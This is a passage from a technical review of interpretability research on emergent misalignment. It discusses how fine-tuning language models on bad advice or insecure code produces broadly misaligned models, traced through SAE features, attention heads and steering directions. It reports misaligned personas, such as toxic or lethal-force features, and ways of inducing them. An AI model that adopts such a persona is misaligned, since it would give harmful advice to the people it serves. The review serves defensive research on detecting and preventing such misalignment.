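Averaging over training domains makes it harder to find features that belong to only one of them. Suppose one feature rises by 0.3 in all nine of Wang and colleagues' models, while another rises by 1.8 in the health model and not at all in the others. Their averages are 0.3 and 0.2, so the general feature ranks higher even though the health feature changes six times as much in its own domain. Averaging could therefore have kept narrower features off the list, but it did not create the toxic persona result, since Wang and colleagues report that a single misaligned model is enough to find the most relevant features.

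Vetter and colleagues ranked features separately for each domain but gave priority to those that appeared in several rankings. They also looked for feature descriptions involving jailbreaks, manipulation, toxic content or sarcasm, which earlier work had led them to expect. The random-feature control shows that these choices helped them find features that cause misalignment, but it does not test whether such features are usually general.

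Despite this preference, not all the features they found were general. Of the 25 that caused misalignment, 12 were among the 200 largest increases in activation in all three domains, five in two domains and eight in only one. Gemma 2's feature for sarcastic praise, for example, ranked fourth for both legal and medical training and fifth for security training. In contrast, Gemma 3's feature for advocating lethal force ranked 200th for legal training and 4,063rd for medical training, and it became less active after security training.

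The eight features that stood out in only one domain are not obviously specific to that domain's harms. For example, a feature for advice about infidelity reached the top 200 only after security training. These rankings show that different training data can strengthen different features, but they don't show that the model represents legal, medical and security harm separately.

The advice datasets also share a task, which is to answer a person's question badly. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) varied the subject and the task separately in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Misalignment remained substantial when the subject changed and the task stayed the same, but fell sharply when the task changed, even between similar subjects. Some of the recurrence that Wang and colleagues found could therefore come from the shared task. The insecure-code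 model's distinctive pattern could likewise come from its different task, or from the different way its data was generated.

Attention heads, the separate units within an attention block, also provide evidence of a shared mechanism. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one each on bad medical, financial and extreme-sports advice, and ranked the heads by their contribution to misalignment. Three heads were among the top five in all three copies. When the researchers replaced the contributions of each copy's top five heads with those from the original model, misalignment fell from 38.9 to 22.9 per cent in the medical copy, from 50.7 to 12.5 per cent in the financial copy and from 41.7 to 11.1 per cent in the sports copy. The overlap in heads can't result from selecting SAE features that recur, but all three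 datasets again consisted of advice.

Other forms of misalignment may not share a direction. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) studies models that become misaligned after training on aligned data. The misalignment directions for different datasets were nearly perpendicular, which the paper treats as strong evidence against a single "evilness" vector. However, the reported cosine similarities are averages over layers, so they could hide some overlap in a few middle layers.

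### Which depths the studies cover

Wang and colleagues examined one layer of GPT-4o, so their results cannot show that persona features are more common, more general or more effective there than in other layers. The same is true of OpenAI's results on assistant features, which come from the same SAE. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a method for preventing emergent misalignment by blocking selected features during training, and it also uses an SAE at one fixed layer.

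Vetter and colleagues compared layers and report that features for prompt structure dominated the early layers, persona features were clearest in the middle layers, and features for output structure dominated the later layers. This order resembles the general stages of processing that Lad and colleagues proposed, in which models form abstract features before they prepare the output.

However, "early", "middle" and "later" are relative to the layers examined in each model. Llama's later layer is at 47 per cent depth, slightly shallower than the middle layers of the other three models. Qwen's early layer, at 39 per cent, is deeper than Llama's middle one. The study examined a layer beyond the main one only in Llama and Gemma 3, and no layer beyond 65 per cent depth. The results therefore leave out the last third of every model, where the hypothesis most clearly predicts domain-specific features.

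Even if the order holds, the later features would not support the hypothesis, because a feature for the structure of an answer could be equally active in a fake invoice and a recipe. Vetter and colleagues do not report that features for single kinds of harm replaced the persona features. They found that steering outside the main layers had much weaker effects, but they lacked the resources for a systematic search across layers and acknowledge that they may have missed relevant features elsewhere.

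Arditi and Chen covered more of the network, using SAEs at every fourth layer of both models. At each layer, they steered with the 200 features most similar to the change from fine-tuning and measured the effect on 32 multiple-choice questions. The features with the strongest effects were concentrated around layers 7 to 11 in Llama (22 to 34 per cent depth) and 11 to 15 in Qwen (39 to 54 per cent). These results suggest that interventions on misalignment work best around or somewhat before the middle of these models.

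These results do not show that features in the middle layers are more general, because Arditi and Chen trained on medical advice alone and measured the strength of each feature's effect, not how many domains it responds to. A feature added at a late layer also has fewer layers left to act through, so it may have little effect even if it represents harm clearly. Arditi and Chen also point out that a feature that merely favours the answer "A" can look in this test as if it causes misalignment.

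The features researchers find at a layer also depend on the SAE. In preliminary tests at Llama's layer 11, Arditi and Chen found substantially fewer features relevant to misalignment with an SAE trained only on pretraining text than with SAEs trained partly or wholly on chats. A comparison across layers would have to use SAEs with the same training text and dictionary size.

Persona features also relate only to a model's tendency to behave in misaligned ways, so they need not appear in the same layers where the model detects harm in a request.

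The middle layers also contain features for more specific kinds of harm. Among the ten features that Arditi and Chen selected at Llama's layer 11, one responds to scams and fraud. At Qwen's layer 15, one responds to attacks that inject malicious code into websites and databases, and another to climate-change denial. A language model wrote these labels from the texts that activated each feature most, so the features may be broader than their labels. If the labels are roughly right, features for general personas and for specific harms coexist at 34 per cent depth in Llama and 54 per cent in Qwen. This would contradict a strict version of the hypothesis, in which specific harms appear only in later layers.

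## Comparing sparse autoencoder features across layers

If a general representation of harm splits into specific ones, SAE features for different harms should be close together in the middle layers and further apart in later layers. Researchers have measured how close harm-related features are to other groups of features at every layer of several models. One study found that they were closest in early layers, and another found that the depth at which they were closest differed between model families. Both results depend on the SAEs as well as the models, because each layer has its own SAE.

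### Misalignment as a side effect of nearby directions

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) propose in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* that emergent misalignment is a side effect of superposition, in which features overlap because a model stores more of them than it has dimensions. Training that strengthens features for insecure code would therefore also strengthen nearby features, some of which may be toxic.

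Suppose that fine-tuning pushes an activation h by an amount a along d_i, the direction of feature i. If the SAE measures feature j by taking the inner product of h with d_j, then

Δh ≈ a d_i

Δf_j ≈ a (d_i · d_j)

For directions of length one, the inner product is the cosine similarity. With a = 10, a toxic feature whose cosine similarity with the insecure-code feature is 0.209 rises by 2.09, and one whose similarity is 0.047 rises by 0.47. If the activation threshold is 1, only the first feature becomes active.

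The calculation is a simplification. Fine-tuning changes weights, so it might not push activations along a single feature's direction. The second step also assumes that the SAE uses the same direction to detect a feature and to rebuild the activation from it. If it detects feature j along a different direction e_j, the change is a (e_j · d_i), and the closeness of d_i and d_j no longer determines the spillover.

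Wang and colleagues proposed that the toxic persona feature helps to predict bad advice, but the superposition account does not require toxic features to help with the training task.

### Closeness to toxic features

To test their account, Minegishi and colleagues fine-tuned five open models on secure or insecure code. They selected the 100 SAE features whose activity correlated most with insecure code, and did the same for secure code and toxic text. They averaged the highest cosine similarities between each group of code features and the toxic features. The table also gives the number of misaligned answers after each kind of fine-tuning. None of the models gave misaligned answers before fine-tuning.

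| Model | Secure code: cosine | Insecure code: cosine | Secure code: misaligned answers | Insecure code: misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.047 | 0.209 | 56 | 97 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.044 | 0.173 | 16 | 63 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.051 | 0.139 | 0 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.045 | 0.303 | 11 | 35 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.076 | 0.168 | 11 | 81 |

Bad advice gave similar results in Gemma-2 2B, with cosines of 0.254 for health, 0.270 for careers and 0.280 for law, compared with about 0.05 for good advice in each domain.

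The values for secure code are close to chance. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2 2B, the largest of 100 cosines between random directions would average about 0.052. Features for insecure code, by contrast, are clearly closer to toxic features than random directions are.

However, closeness does not predict misalignment well. Llama has the highest cosine but gave fewer misaligned answers than three of the other models. Within the Gemma family, cosine and misalignment both fall as the models get larger, but this compares only three models. Secure code is also a problem for the account, since it caused 56 misaligned answers in Gemma-2 2B although its features were at chance distance from the toxic ones.

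The toxic features also represent something narrower than harm. When Minegishi and colleagues applied the logit lens to them, it returned mostly swear words and insults at nearly every layer of Gemma-2 2B. They suggest that online discussions of insecure code often contain such language, which could bring the directions for insecure code and toxicity closer together during pretraining. But a model can help with fraud politely, so we can infer little about how it represents fraud from closeness to offensive language.

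### The peak in early layers

Minegishi and colleagues repeated the comparison at each layer of Gemma-2 2B, Gemma-2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B. At nearly every layer, toxic features were closer to features for insecure code and bad advice than to features for secure code and good advice. The similarity was highest in the earlier layers.

This is some evidence against a shared representation that first forms in the middle of the network. The evidence is indirect because the researchers compared each domain with toxic text, not with the other domains. Features for bad health advice and bad legal advice could each lie near toxic features but not near each other.

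The measure may also count some features twice. A feature can be among the 100 most correlated with insecure code and among the 100 most correlated with toxic text, and Minegishi and colleagues describe no step that removes such features. A feature in both groups has a cosine of 1 with itself. If a share x of the insecure-code features were also in the toxic group and the rest were at the level of secure code, the average in Gemma-2 2B would be

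x + (1 − x) · 0.047

This equals 0.209 when x is 0.17. Seventeen shared features out of 100 could therefore produce the whole difference, even if no two distinct features were unusually close.

Such an overlap would mean that some features respond to both insecure code and toxic text. This would be evidence for general features, not for spillover between neighbouring ones. The selection method makes overlap more likely. The researchers asked the model to classify each piece of code as insecure or secure and read the features just before its answer. If they also asked it to classify toxic text in a similar way, both groups could include features that indicate the model is about to give a negative verdict.

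### Filtering the training data

Minegishi and colleagues also used toxic features to filter training data. They mixed secure and insecure code, removed the half whose activations were most similar to those features, and fine-tuned Gemma-2 2B on the rest. The number of misaligned answers fell from 87 to 57. Removing a random half left 84, and removing the half that a language model judged most dangerous left 59. In Gemma-2 9B, the number fell from 62 to 27, compared with 53 after random removal.

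The filter works better than chance, but it may only have separated insecure from secure code. Training Gemma-2 2B on secure code alone produced 56 misaligned answers, almost the same as the 57 after filtering. If so, any method that recognised insecure code could have done as well, regardless of why such code causes misalignment.

Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is mainly correlational. They did not move toxic features closer to or further from the others to see whether misalignment changed.

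### Harm features and language

Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, studied whether harm features are specific to the language of the prompt. They asked three models potentially harmful technology questions in eight languages and used language models to judge the answers. At each layer, they selected the five SAE features that best predicted a harmful answer and the five that best identified each language. Their harm features therefore relate to generating harmful answers rather than recognizing harm.

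The researchers divided each model's layers into thirds and measured how similar the directions of harm features and language features were. The table gives the results in standard deviations above or below each model's average.

| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −0.53 | −0.01 | +0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | −0.59 | +0.12 | +0.54 |
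| Gemma-2-9B-IT | +0.23 | +0.32 | −0.55 |

In Llama and Qwen, harm features were most entangled with language in the late layers, where the average cosine similarities were 0.30 and 0.34. In Gemma, the late-layer similarities were only about 0.08 to 0.13. As a result, when Upadhyaya and Sikdar set the top five harm features for Hindi to zero, Llama and Qwen often stopped answering in Hindi, while Gemma continued to.

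They also compared the harm features of different languages. These overlapped little in early layers and much more in middle layers. In Llama, the overlap was modest again in late layers, which is the pattern the hypothesis predicts for kinds of harm. In Qwen, it was highest in late layers, where the harm features for Arabic and Russian had a cosine similarity of 0.68.

The early layers are hard to interpret because no feature there predicted harmful answers much better than chance, so the top five features were nearly arbitrary. The contrast between model families may also come partly from the SAEs, since Upadhyaya and Sikdar trained their own for Llama and Qwen but used a published set, Gemma Scope, for Gemma.

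### Feature splitting

An SAE with a larger dictionary often replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones, which researchers call feature splitting. In a related effect called absorption, a narrow feature takes over part of a broad one's role, so the broad feature doesn't activate on some inputs where it should.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives an example in which the activations for "cat" and "dog" each combine a shared "pet" component with one specific to that animal. An SAE with one feature learns a blend that responds to both animals. With two features, it learns "pet and cat" and "pet and dog", and neither responds to both. With three, it learns separate features for "cat", "dog" and "pet", and the "pet" feature responds to both animals.

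If fraud and malware share a harm component, an SAE with three features for them at a middle layer might learn a general harm feature, while an SAE with only two at a late layer might not, even if the model represented them identically at both layers. Using dictionaries of equal size does not guarantee a fair comparison, because one layer may have more unrelated concepts competing for the same number of features.

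An SAE can also spread one concept over many features. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AlignSAE*, measure this with an effective number of features. If p_k is feature k's share of the total activation for a concept, then

effective number = exp(−Σ p_k log p_k)

The effective number of features is 4 when four features have equal shares, and about 1.2 when their shares are 97, 1, 1 and 1 per cent. In ordinary SAEs trained on GPT-2, it was in the hundreds to thousands at every layer for six types of biographical fact, such as a person's employer or city of birth. Some of these features probably respond to any question about a person, so the number overstates how fragmented each concept is. Still, a researcher who looks for a single fraud feature at each layer could miss most of what the SAE contains about fraud.

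Their own method reserves one feature for each concept and uses labelled examples to link the two. At layer 6 of GPT-2's 12 layers, each reserved feature matched its concept perfectly on test questions, but at layer 0 the accuracy was 24 per cent. Researchers could reserve features for kinds of harm in the same way. But Yang, Guo and colleagues point out that the training imposes the one-to-one match, so it may not reflect how the model organises the concepts.

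### Choosing an SAE for safety concepts

In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) show how much the number of safety features depends on the SAE's settings. They trained several SAEs at layer 17 of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which has 36 layers, and counted the features related to pornography, politics, violence or terror. Each SAE had 20,480 features, but the limit on how many could be active at once varied. On the MLP output, they found 366 safety features at a limit of 20, 1,160 at 200, 775 at 500, 264 at 1,000 and none at 2,000. On the residual stream, they found 505 at a limit of 200.

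These differences are large enough to create or hide almost any trend across layers. A researcher who used a limit of 200 at a middle layer and 1,000 at a late one might conclude that the model had lost most of its safety features between those layers.

Labelling every feature of every SAE is expensive, so Weng and colleagues developed a quicker way to choose between SAEs. They pair each risky query with a similar one that leaves out the risky concept, then count the features that are active only on the risky query in more than 25 per cent of pairs. The SAE with 1,160 safety features also scored highest on this test, with 406 features above the threshold. They tuned the settings only at layer 17, and the best settings may differ at other layers, so using this test to choose the best SAE at each layer would make comparisons between layers fairer.

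They also followed a request about the sexual exploitation of a child through five layers. At layer 0, features responded to single words, such as terms for trade, family relationships and sex. At layer 8, the active features included one for sensitive content related to children and others for any use of the word "sex". Layer 17 included features for sexual exploitation and human trafficking. Features for violent sexual crime were active at layer 26, and one for adult content that requires moderation at the last layer.

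This sequence goes from words to specific harms to a broad category, which is closer to the rival account, in which specific forms merge into a general one. But it is a single example, and Weng and colleagues connected the layers using a language model's descriptions of the features.

### Features that do not recur

Two SAEs can differ even if researchers train them on the same layer with the same data and settings. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose compared SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. In Llama-3-8B, the SAEs shared only about 30 per cent of their features. Agreement was lower for larger dictionaries, so a larger SAE may reveal more specific harms but identify each one less reliably.

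In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that, in several models, the features that matter most to the model recur less often across training runs than other features. They ranked features by how much the model's predictions worsened without them. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another training run, compared with about 27 of 50 random ones.

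The cause is a few extremely large values in the activations, which can put up to 99.9 per cent of the variance along one direction. Many SAEs limit how many features are active but not how strongly, so they can rebuild this direction from many different combinations of features, and each training run finds a different one. Removing any one feature from a combination upsets the balance between the rest, so that feature looks important.

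The share of features that recur varies with depth. In Pythia-1.4B, which has 24 layers, 14 per cent of the top 50 features recurred at layer 3, 8 per cent at layer 12 and 96 per cent at the last layer. A study that compared the most important features in the middle and at the end of this model would therefore mostly compare accidents of training in the middle with stable features at the end. The recurrence rate also varies between models. At the middle layer, it was about 6 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B, 56 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B and 87 to 92 per cent in two Gemma-2 models.

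Delisle and Tan largely corrected this by removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards, which raised recurrence in the affected models to between 73 and 99.5 per cent. Studies of harm may be less affected because they usually choose features by their association with harmful text or by steering. But even after the correction, only 44 to 68 per cent of all features recurred, so a harm feature that appears at one layer and not at the next may be missing only by chance in training.

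### Matching features between layers

Several methods try to identify the same feature in the dictionaries of different layers. The simplest matches features whose directions are closest. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) warns that this can fail if the residual stream gradually changes how it encodes information, because two features may then have the same meaning but different directions.

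*Mechanistic Permutability* (2024) instead pairs all the features of two layers at once by comparing the SAEs' weights, without running any text through the model. Match quality depends on how many features are active at a time and drops when there are more than 100. A one-to-one pairing also cannot show one feature splitting into several. If a general harm feature split into separate features for fraud and malware, the method could match only one of them to the original and would have to pair the other with a different feature.

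A table of connections between every pair of features avoids this restriction. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) describes a table computed by multiplying the directions one SAE writes at layer A by those another SAE detects at layer B. If a general harm feature divided into specific ones, it would have strong connections to several later features. These connections alone would not prove a division, however, since the general feature could continue alongside the specific ones.

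Searching for similar directions also misses many of the connections that affect the model. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) examined cases in which a feature already in the residual stream combines with one added by the MLP to produce a feature at the next layer. Between layers 7 and 8 of Pythia-160M, removing the MLP feature had a strong effect in 38,125 such cases. In 88 per cent of them, neither source feature had a cosine of 0.7 or more with the resulting feature. In a smaller check on Gemma-3-4B, the figure was 53.6 per cent. New harm features could arise in this way, and a search for similar directions would not show where they came from.

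Other methods learn features for several layers together. A transcoder, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, predicts an MLP's output from its input through a sparse set of features. In a cross-layer transcoder, which *CLT-Forge* (2026) describes, features from earlier layers can also contribute to the outputs of later ones:

predicted MLP output at layer l = W(1→l) a(1) + W(2→l) a(2) + … + W(l→l) a(l)

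Here a(1) contains the feature strengths at layer 1, and W(1→l) maps them to their contribution at layer l. A feature that forms at layer 10 and still matters at layer 20 can then remain one feature, whereas separate SAEs would often learn it again at each layer. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) mentions this redundancy as a drawback of training an SAE for every layer.

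A crosscoder uses one dictionary for the activations of several layers or models and gives each feature a separate direction in each of them. The lengths of these directions show where the feature is strong. For a middle and a late layer, one could compute

late share = |d_late| / (|d_middle| + |d_late|)

after scaling the activations of both layers to a similar size. If general harm gave way to specific harms, the general harm feature should have a late share near 0, and the features for fraud and malware should have late shares near 1. Values near 0.5 for all of them would mean that general and specific features coexist at both depths.

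Researchers do not appear to have run this test. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) used crosscoders and a similar ratio to compare models before and after alignment training. Their data concerned preferences between answers, not kinds of harm, and they averaged the activations of three neighbouring layers. In *CRaFT*, Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026) applied cross-layer transcoders to refusal in Gemma-3-1B. This is closer to the question, but they did not separate fraud from malware. A crosscoder would also need the correction for massive activations. In Delisle and Tan's tests on Pythia-1.4B, 3 to 4 per cent of the most important crosscoder features recurred without the correction, compared with 83 to 93 per cent with it.

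## Changing activations at chosen layers

Researchers can compare layers without using separate SAEs by changing the activations at one layer and measuring the effect later in the model. When Park and colleagues did this with signals for single kinds of harm, later layers represented general harm more strongly, which is roughly the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. The most direct support for the hypothesis comes from a short forum comment about training single layers of a model so that it gives bad advice.

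### Steering with category residuals

Park and colleagues computed the general harm direction g and the category residuals r_c at every layer of Gemma-2-9B-IT, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using their topic-matched pairs, 20 for each of CatQA's 55 subcategories. They then gave the models 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca and added α|g| r̂_c to the activations at every layer, where r̂_c is the category residual scaled to length one. They set α to 0.25 for Gemma and Llama and to 0.6 for Qwen, which hardly reacted to 0.25, so effect sizes can't be compared between models. Because of the scaling, the vectors added at a given layer were equally long for all categories, even though some residuals are very short. The experiment therefore shows what each direction can do, not how much it contributes when a model reads a real harmful request.

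Park and colleagues measured harm judgements by adapting the reply inversion test and counting how often the answer changed from "No" to "Certainly". They found the strong effects already mentioned for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence, and smaller ones for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violation. The residuals for the other five categories, which include malware, fraud and economic harm, had little or no effect.

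The order of the categories was very similar across models. The table gives the rank correlations, which equal 1 when two models put the categories in the same order.

| Models compared | Harm judgement | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma and Llama | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Gemma and Qwen | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Llama and Qwen | 0.89 | 0.59 |

The models agreed less about refusal. The residual for adult content caused the most refusals in Gemma and Qwen but came only fifth in Llama. Within each model, categories that raised harm judgements more also tended to cause more refusals, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.94. (Park and colleagues detected refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I cannot" or "advise against", so they may have missed some and miscounted others.)

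Park and colleagues conclude that some residuals carry harmfulness beyond the topic of their category. The agreement between models makes it unlikely that the effects on judgement are noise, but the agreement could come from the prompts. The example pair for adult content contrasts a pornographic screenplay with a romantic drama, so the residual may represent only explicit sex, which all three models have learned to treat as harmful. The example pair for malware contrasts a virus that deletes files with a tool that backs them up. Much of that difference may be general harm, which the subtraction removes.

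These two tests also lack a comparison with random directions. This matters because in Reblitz-Richardson's version of the reply inversion test, a harm direction did no better than random directions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

### Specific signals that feed a general one

In a third experiment, Park and colleagues changed one layer at a time. At the last token of a harmless instruction, they replaced the activation x by

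x + β|x| r̂_c

with β equal to 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6. At every later layer, they measured how much the cosine similarity between the activation and that layer's general harm direction had changed. They averaged these changes over all the later layers and repeated the procedure with five random directions, which were also perpendicular to general harm at the layer of injection.

Most category residuals caused an increase, which was larger at higher values of β and usually largest when the researchers injected the residual in the middle-to-later layers. The results were similar on a second set of 100 instructions.

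A small example shows how a vector with no general component can acquire one. As before, let the general direction be (1, 0) and the category vector (3, 4), which leaves the residual (0, 4). Suppose the next layer multiplies its input by a matrix with the rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 1). The new first entry is 1 · 0 + 0.5 · 4 = 2, and the second entry stays at 4. The result is (2, 4), whose cosine similarity with (1, 0) is

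2 / √(2² + 4²) ≈ 0.45

The layer has read the specific entry from the residual stream and added half of it to the general one. A real model might do this if it first detected that a request involved explicit sex or racial abuse and then used that to classify the request as harmful. The specific signal would then contribute to the general one, as in the rival account in which specific forms merge.

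The experiment does not rule out an effect in the other direction, since a later layer could also combine the general signal with the topic to produce a more specific signal, such as one for phishing. One could test this by adding the general harm direction to prompts about different topics and measuring whether the matching category residuals grow at later layers, but Park and colleagues did not do so.

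The peak in the middle-to-later layers is weaker evidence than the increase itself, because averaging over all later layers can produce such a peak. Suppose a residual raises the similarity by 0.1 in layers 21 to 32 of a 32-layer model and nowhere else, wherever the researchers inject it. The average over the later layers is then 0.1 for an injection at layer 20 but only 0.04 for an injection at layer 5, because 15 of the 27 layers after layer 5 show no change. Reporting the change at each later layer separately would solve this problem.

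### A general direction that moves

The increase might also occur without any layer converting specific harm into general harm. The residual stream carries an injected vector forward, while the general harm direction can change from layer to layer. For example, if that direction is (1, 0) at the injection layer and (0.6, 0.8) at a later layer, its cosine with an unchanged injected vector (0, 4) rises from 0 to 0.8.

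Directions for other concepts do change with depth. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) compared difference-of-means directions at the start and end of the layers in which a concept forms, and found a mean cosine similarity of only 0.285. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), which covers four models with 28 to 34 layers, the similarity between a concept's steering directions at different layers was about 0.5 for layers two apart and close to chance for layers eight apart. The exception was the direction for a risk-taking persona, which kept a similarity of 0.4 to 0.5 even between layers 14 to 16 apart. If personas are generally more stable across layers than other concepts, this could help explain why studies of misaligned personas find broad effects, but the evidence comes from a single persona.

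The random directions in Park and colleagues' experiment don't rule out this explanation. A random vector would not be expected to lie near the later harm direction, but the category vectors would, because the general direction is close to their average at every layer. This could be checked simply, without running the model, by computing the cosine between each residual and the general harm directions of later layers. If these cosines were near zero, the increase would have to come from the layers' computations. Even if the general direction only rotated between layers, a component that counted as specific at one layer would count as general at a later one, which is still not the order that the hypothesis predicts.

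Steering that works equally well at several layers is also harder to interpret because directions change between layers. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained a separate steering vector for reasoning at each layer, and these vectors improved performance by similar amounts. But when the shift from an early vector reached a later layer, it was nearly perpendicular to the vector trained there. Steering at two layers can thus change a behaviour equally well through different mechanisms.

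### Shared attention heads

Park and colleagues studied how models judge and refuse requests. Researchers have also intervened on emergent misalignment to test whether different kinds of harmful training change the same parts of a model. Haseeb and Tahir looked for these shared parts among the attention heads of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which has 36 layers with 16 heads each. They fine-tuned three copies of the model, one each on bad medical, financial and extreme-sports advice.

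They traced the heads in four steps.

1. For each copy and layer, they computed a difference-of-means direction between misaligned and aligned answers to 50 prompts.
2. They chose a layer at which to measure this direction. On ten other prompts, fine-tuning had moved the activations towards it most at layer 23 in the medical and financial copies. In the sports copy, layer 35 was ahead by a negligible margin, so they used layer 23 for all three.
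3. They copied the output of one head from a fine-tuned model into the original model and measured how far the activation at layer 23 moved towards the misalignment direction.
4. They repeated this for all 368 heads before layer 23 and ranked them.

Three heads appeared in every copy's top five, one in layer 18 and two in layer 21. If the three lists were random and independent, the expected number of heads on all of them would be about 0.001. The researchers replaced each copy's top five heads and, as a control, also replaced ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

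| Training data | Misaligned answers | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers did not become less coherent. The effect was much weaker for medical advice, where replacing random heads also helped a little.

Haseeb and Tahir also tested whether the three shared heads do the same job in each copy. They measured how strongly a model preferred a fixed misaligned answer to a fixed aligned one, and how much of this preference disappeared when the three heads' outputs came from the original model. They then took the outputs from another fine-tuned copy instead and calculated

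recovery = (preference with the other copy's heads − preference with the original heads) / (normal preference − preference with the original heads)

A value of 1 means that the other copy's heads work as well as the model's own. The mean values for the six combinations ranged from 0.59 (medical heads in the financial model) to 1.19 (sports heads in the medical model). The heads are therefore partly interchangeable, at least by this measure. The experiment did not test whether exchanging them changes the models' answers.

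The percentages in the table come from nine prompts with 16 answers each, and Haseeb and Tahir trained only one model per dataset. The medical copy generated all the fixed answers, which may bias the results in its favour. Measuring at layer 23 excluded heads in the last third of the network from the ranking, and it may have favoured heads shortly before that layer, because few layers come between them and the measurement. The shared heads' position between 50 and 58 per cent depth is therefore not evidence that misalignment arises there.

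It is also unclear whether the heads are specific to misalignment. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) searched five models for the attention heads and MLP blocks that matter for six ordinary tasks, including addition and science questions. With one search method, an average of 56% of the parts found for at least one of two tasks were found for both. Disabling the parts found for one task reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling those found for other tasks.

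By the same measure, any two of Haseeb and Tahir's top-five lists have an overlap of 0.43, and any two of their top-ten lists 0.54. These numbers aren't directly comparable with Li and Subramani's, because most of the shared parts in that study were MLP blocks and Haseeb and Tahir looked only at heads. But overlap between the heads for medical and financial misalignment means little if the heads for an unrelated kind of fine-tuning overlap with them just as much. Haseeb and Tahir replaced the medical copy's five heads in a model trained on good medical advice, which barely changed its preferences, but they didn't trace that model's own most important heads, which the comparison requires. One could also trace models trained to write formally or to answer in rhyme.

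### Advice and code

The three datasets also all consist of advice. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested how much this matters by rewriting training data in a different format but keeping the content. For example, they turned a question about blood donation and its wrong answer into a request for a function and the code for it. Switching from advice or chat to code, or the reverse, lowered misalignment by 52.5 per cent on average.

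They also computed misalignment directions for models trained on different data and compared them at every layer.

| Model | Training data compared | Mean cosine | Range over layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | medical advice, financial advice | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | medical advice, insecure code | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | financial advice, insecure code | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.37 |
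| Qwen2.5-32B | medical advice, the same content as code | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 |

The hypothesis predicts that the directions for two domains are similar in the middle layers and less similar later. The directions for medical and financial advice were about equally similar to each other at all depths, and those for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated at all depths. This is fairly strong evidence against the predicted pattern for misaligned dispositions. However, the directions contrast misaligned answers with aligned ones and don't separate harms by subject, so a model could develop domain-specific signals in late layers that this method misses.

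When Li and colleagues removed the medical model's own misalignment direction at layer 32 of Olmo, its rate of misaligned answers fell from 4.48 to 1.30 per cent. Removing the insecure-code model's direction instead raised the rate to 15.28 per cent. A defence built on a direction from one dataset could therefore increase misaligned answers in a model trained on another.

Nadaf (2026) found evidence for a structure that does include code in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Before any harmful training, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read identical answers after a description of the speaker as either dangerously reckless or careful. The differences in activations between the two descriptions gave a subspace of four directions for each of four domains, including code. The average overlap between domains was 0.513, on a scale where identical subspaces score 1 and random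 ones about 0.0008.

The two results are compatible because Nadaf measured how the model represents a reckless speaker before fine-tuning, while Li and colleagues measured what fine-tuning changed. A model can have a persona that covers every domain even if not every kind of training uses it.

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing the shared subspace from the activations at layers 18, 24 and 30 of 48. Broad misalignment fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing random directions in the same way left it at 27.5 per cent. Misalignment fell by about a third when the subspace was removed only after training. Adding the subspace to the original model made up to 45.4 per cent of its answers misaligned.

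These interventions show that the subspace matters between 38 and 63 per cent depth, but Nadaf changed the three layers together and tested no others. Removing the subspace during training also stopped the model from learning to give bad advice in the domain it was trained on, so it is unclear whether the subspace carries only the general disposition or is needed for any kind of bad advice.

### Narrow and general solutions

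A model trained to give bad medical advice could become a bad adviser in general or only on medical questions. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues asked why fine-tuning leads to the general solution even though the narrow one is enough to fit the training data.

After ordinary training on bad medical advice, a 48-layer model gave bad answers to about 60 per cent of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 per cent of general ones. To obtain the narrow solution, the researchers had to penalise every change in the model's behaviour on other subjects:

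loss = error on bad medical advice + λ · KL(original model, fine-tuned model)

They computed the second term, the KL divergence, on questions from other domains and weighted it by λ. The resulting models gave bad medical advice up to 65 per cent of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. Mixing in good advice on other subjects was not enough to achieve this, because the model either became broadly misaligned or hardly learned to give bad medical advice.

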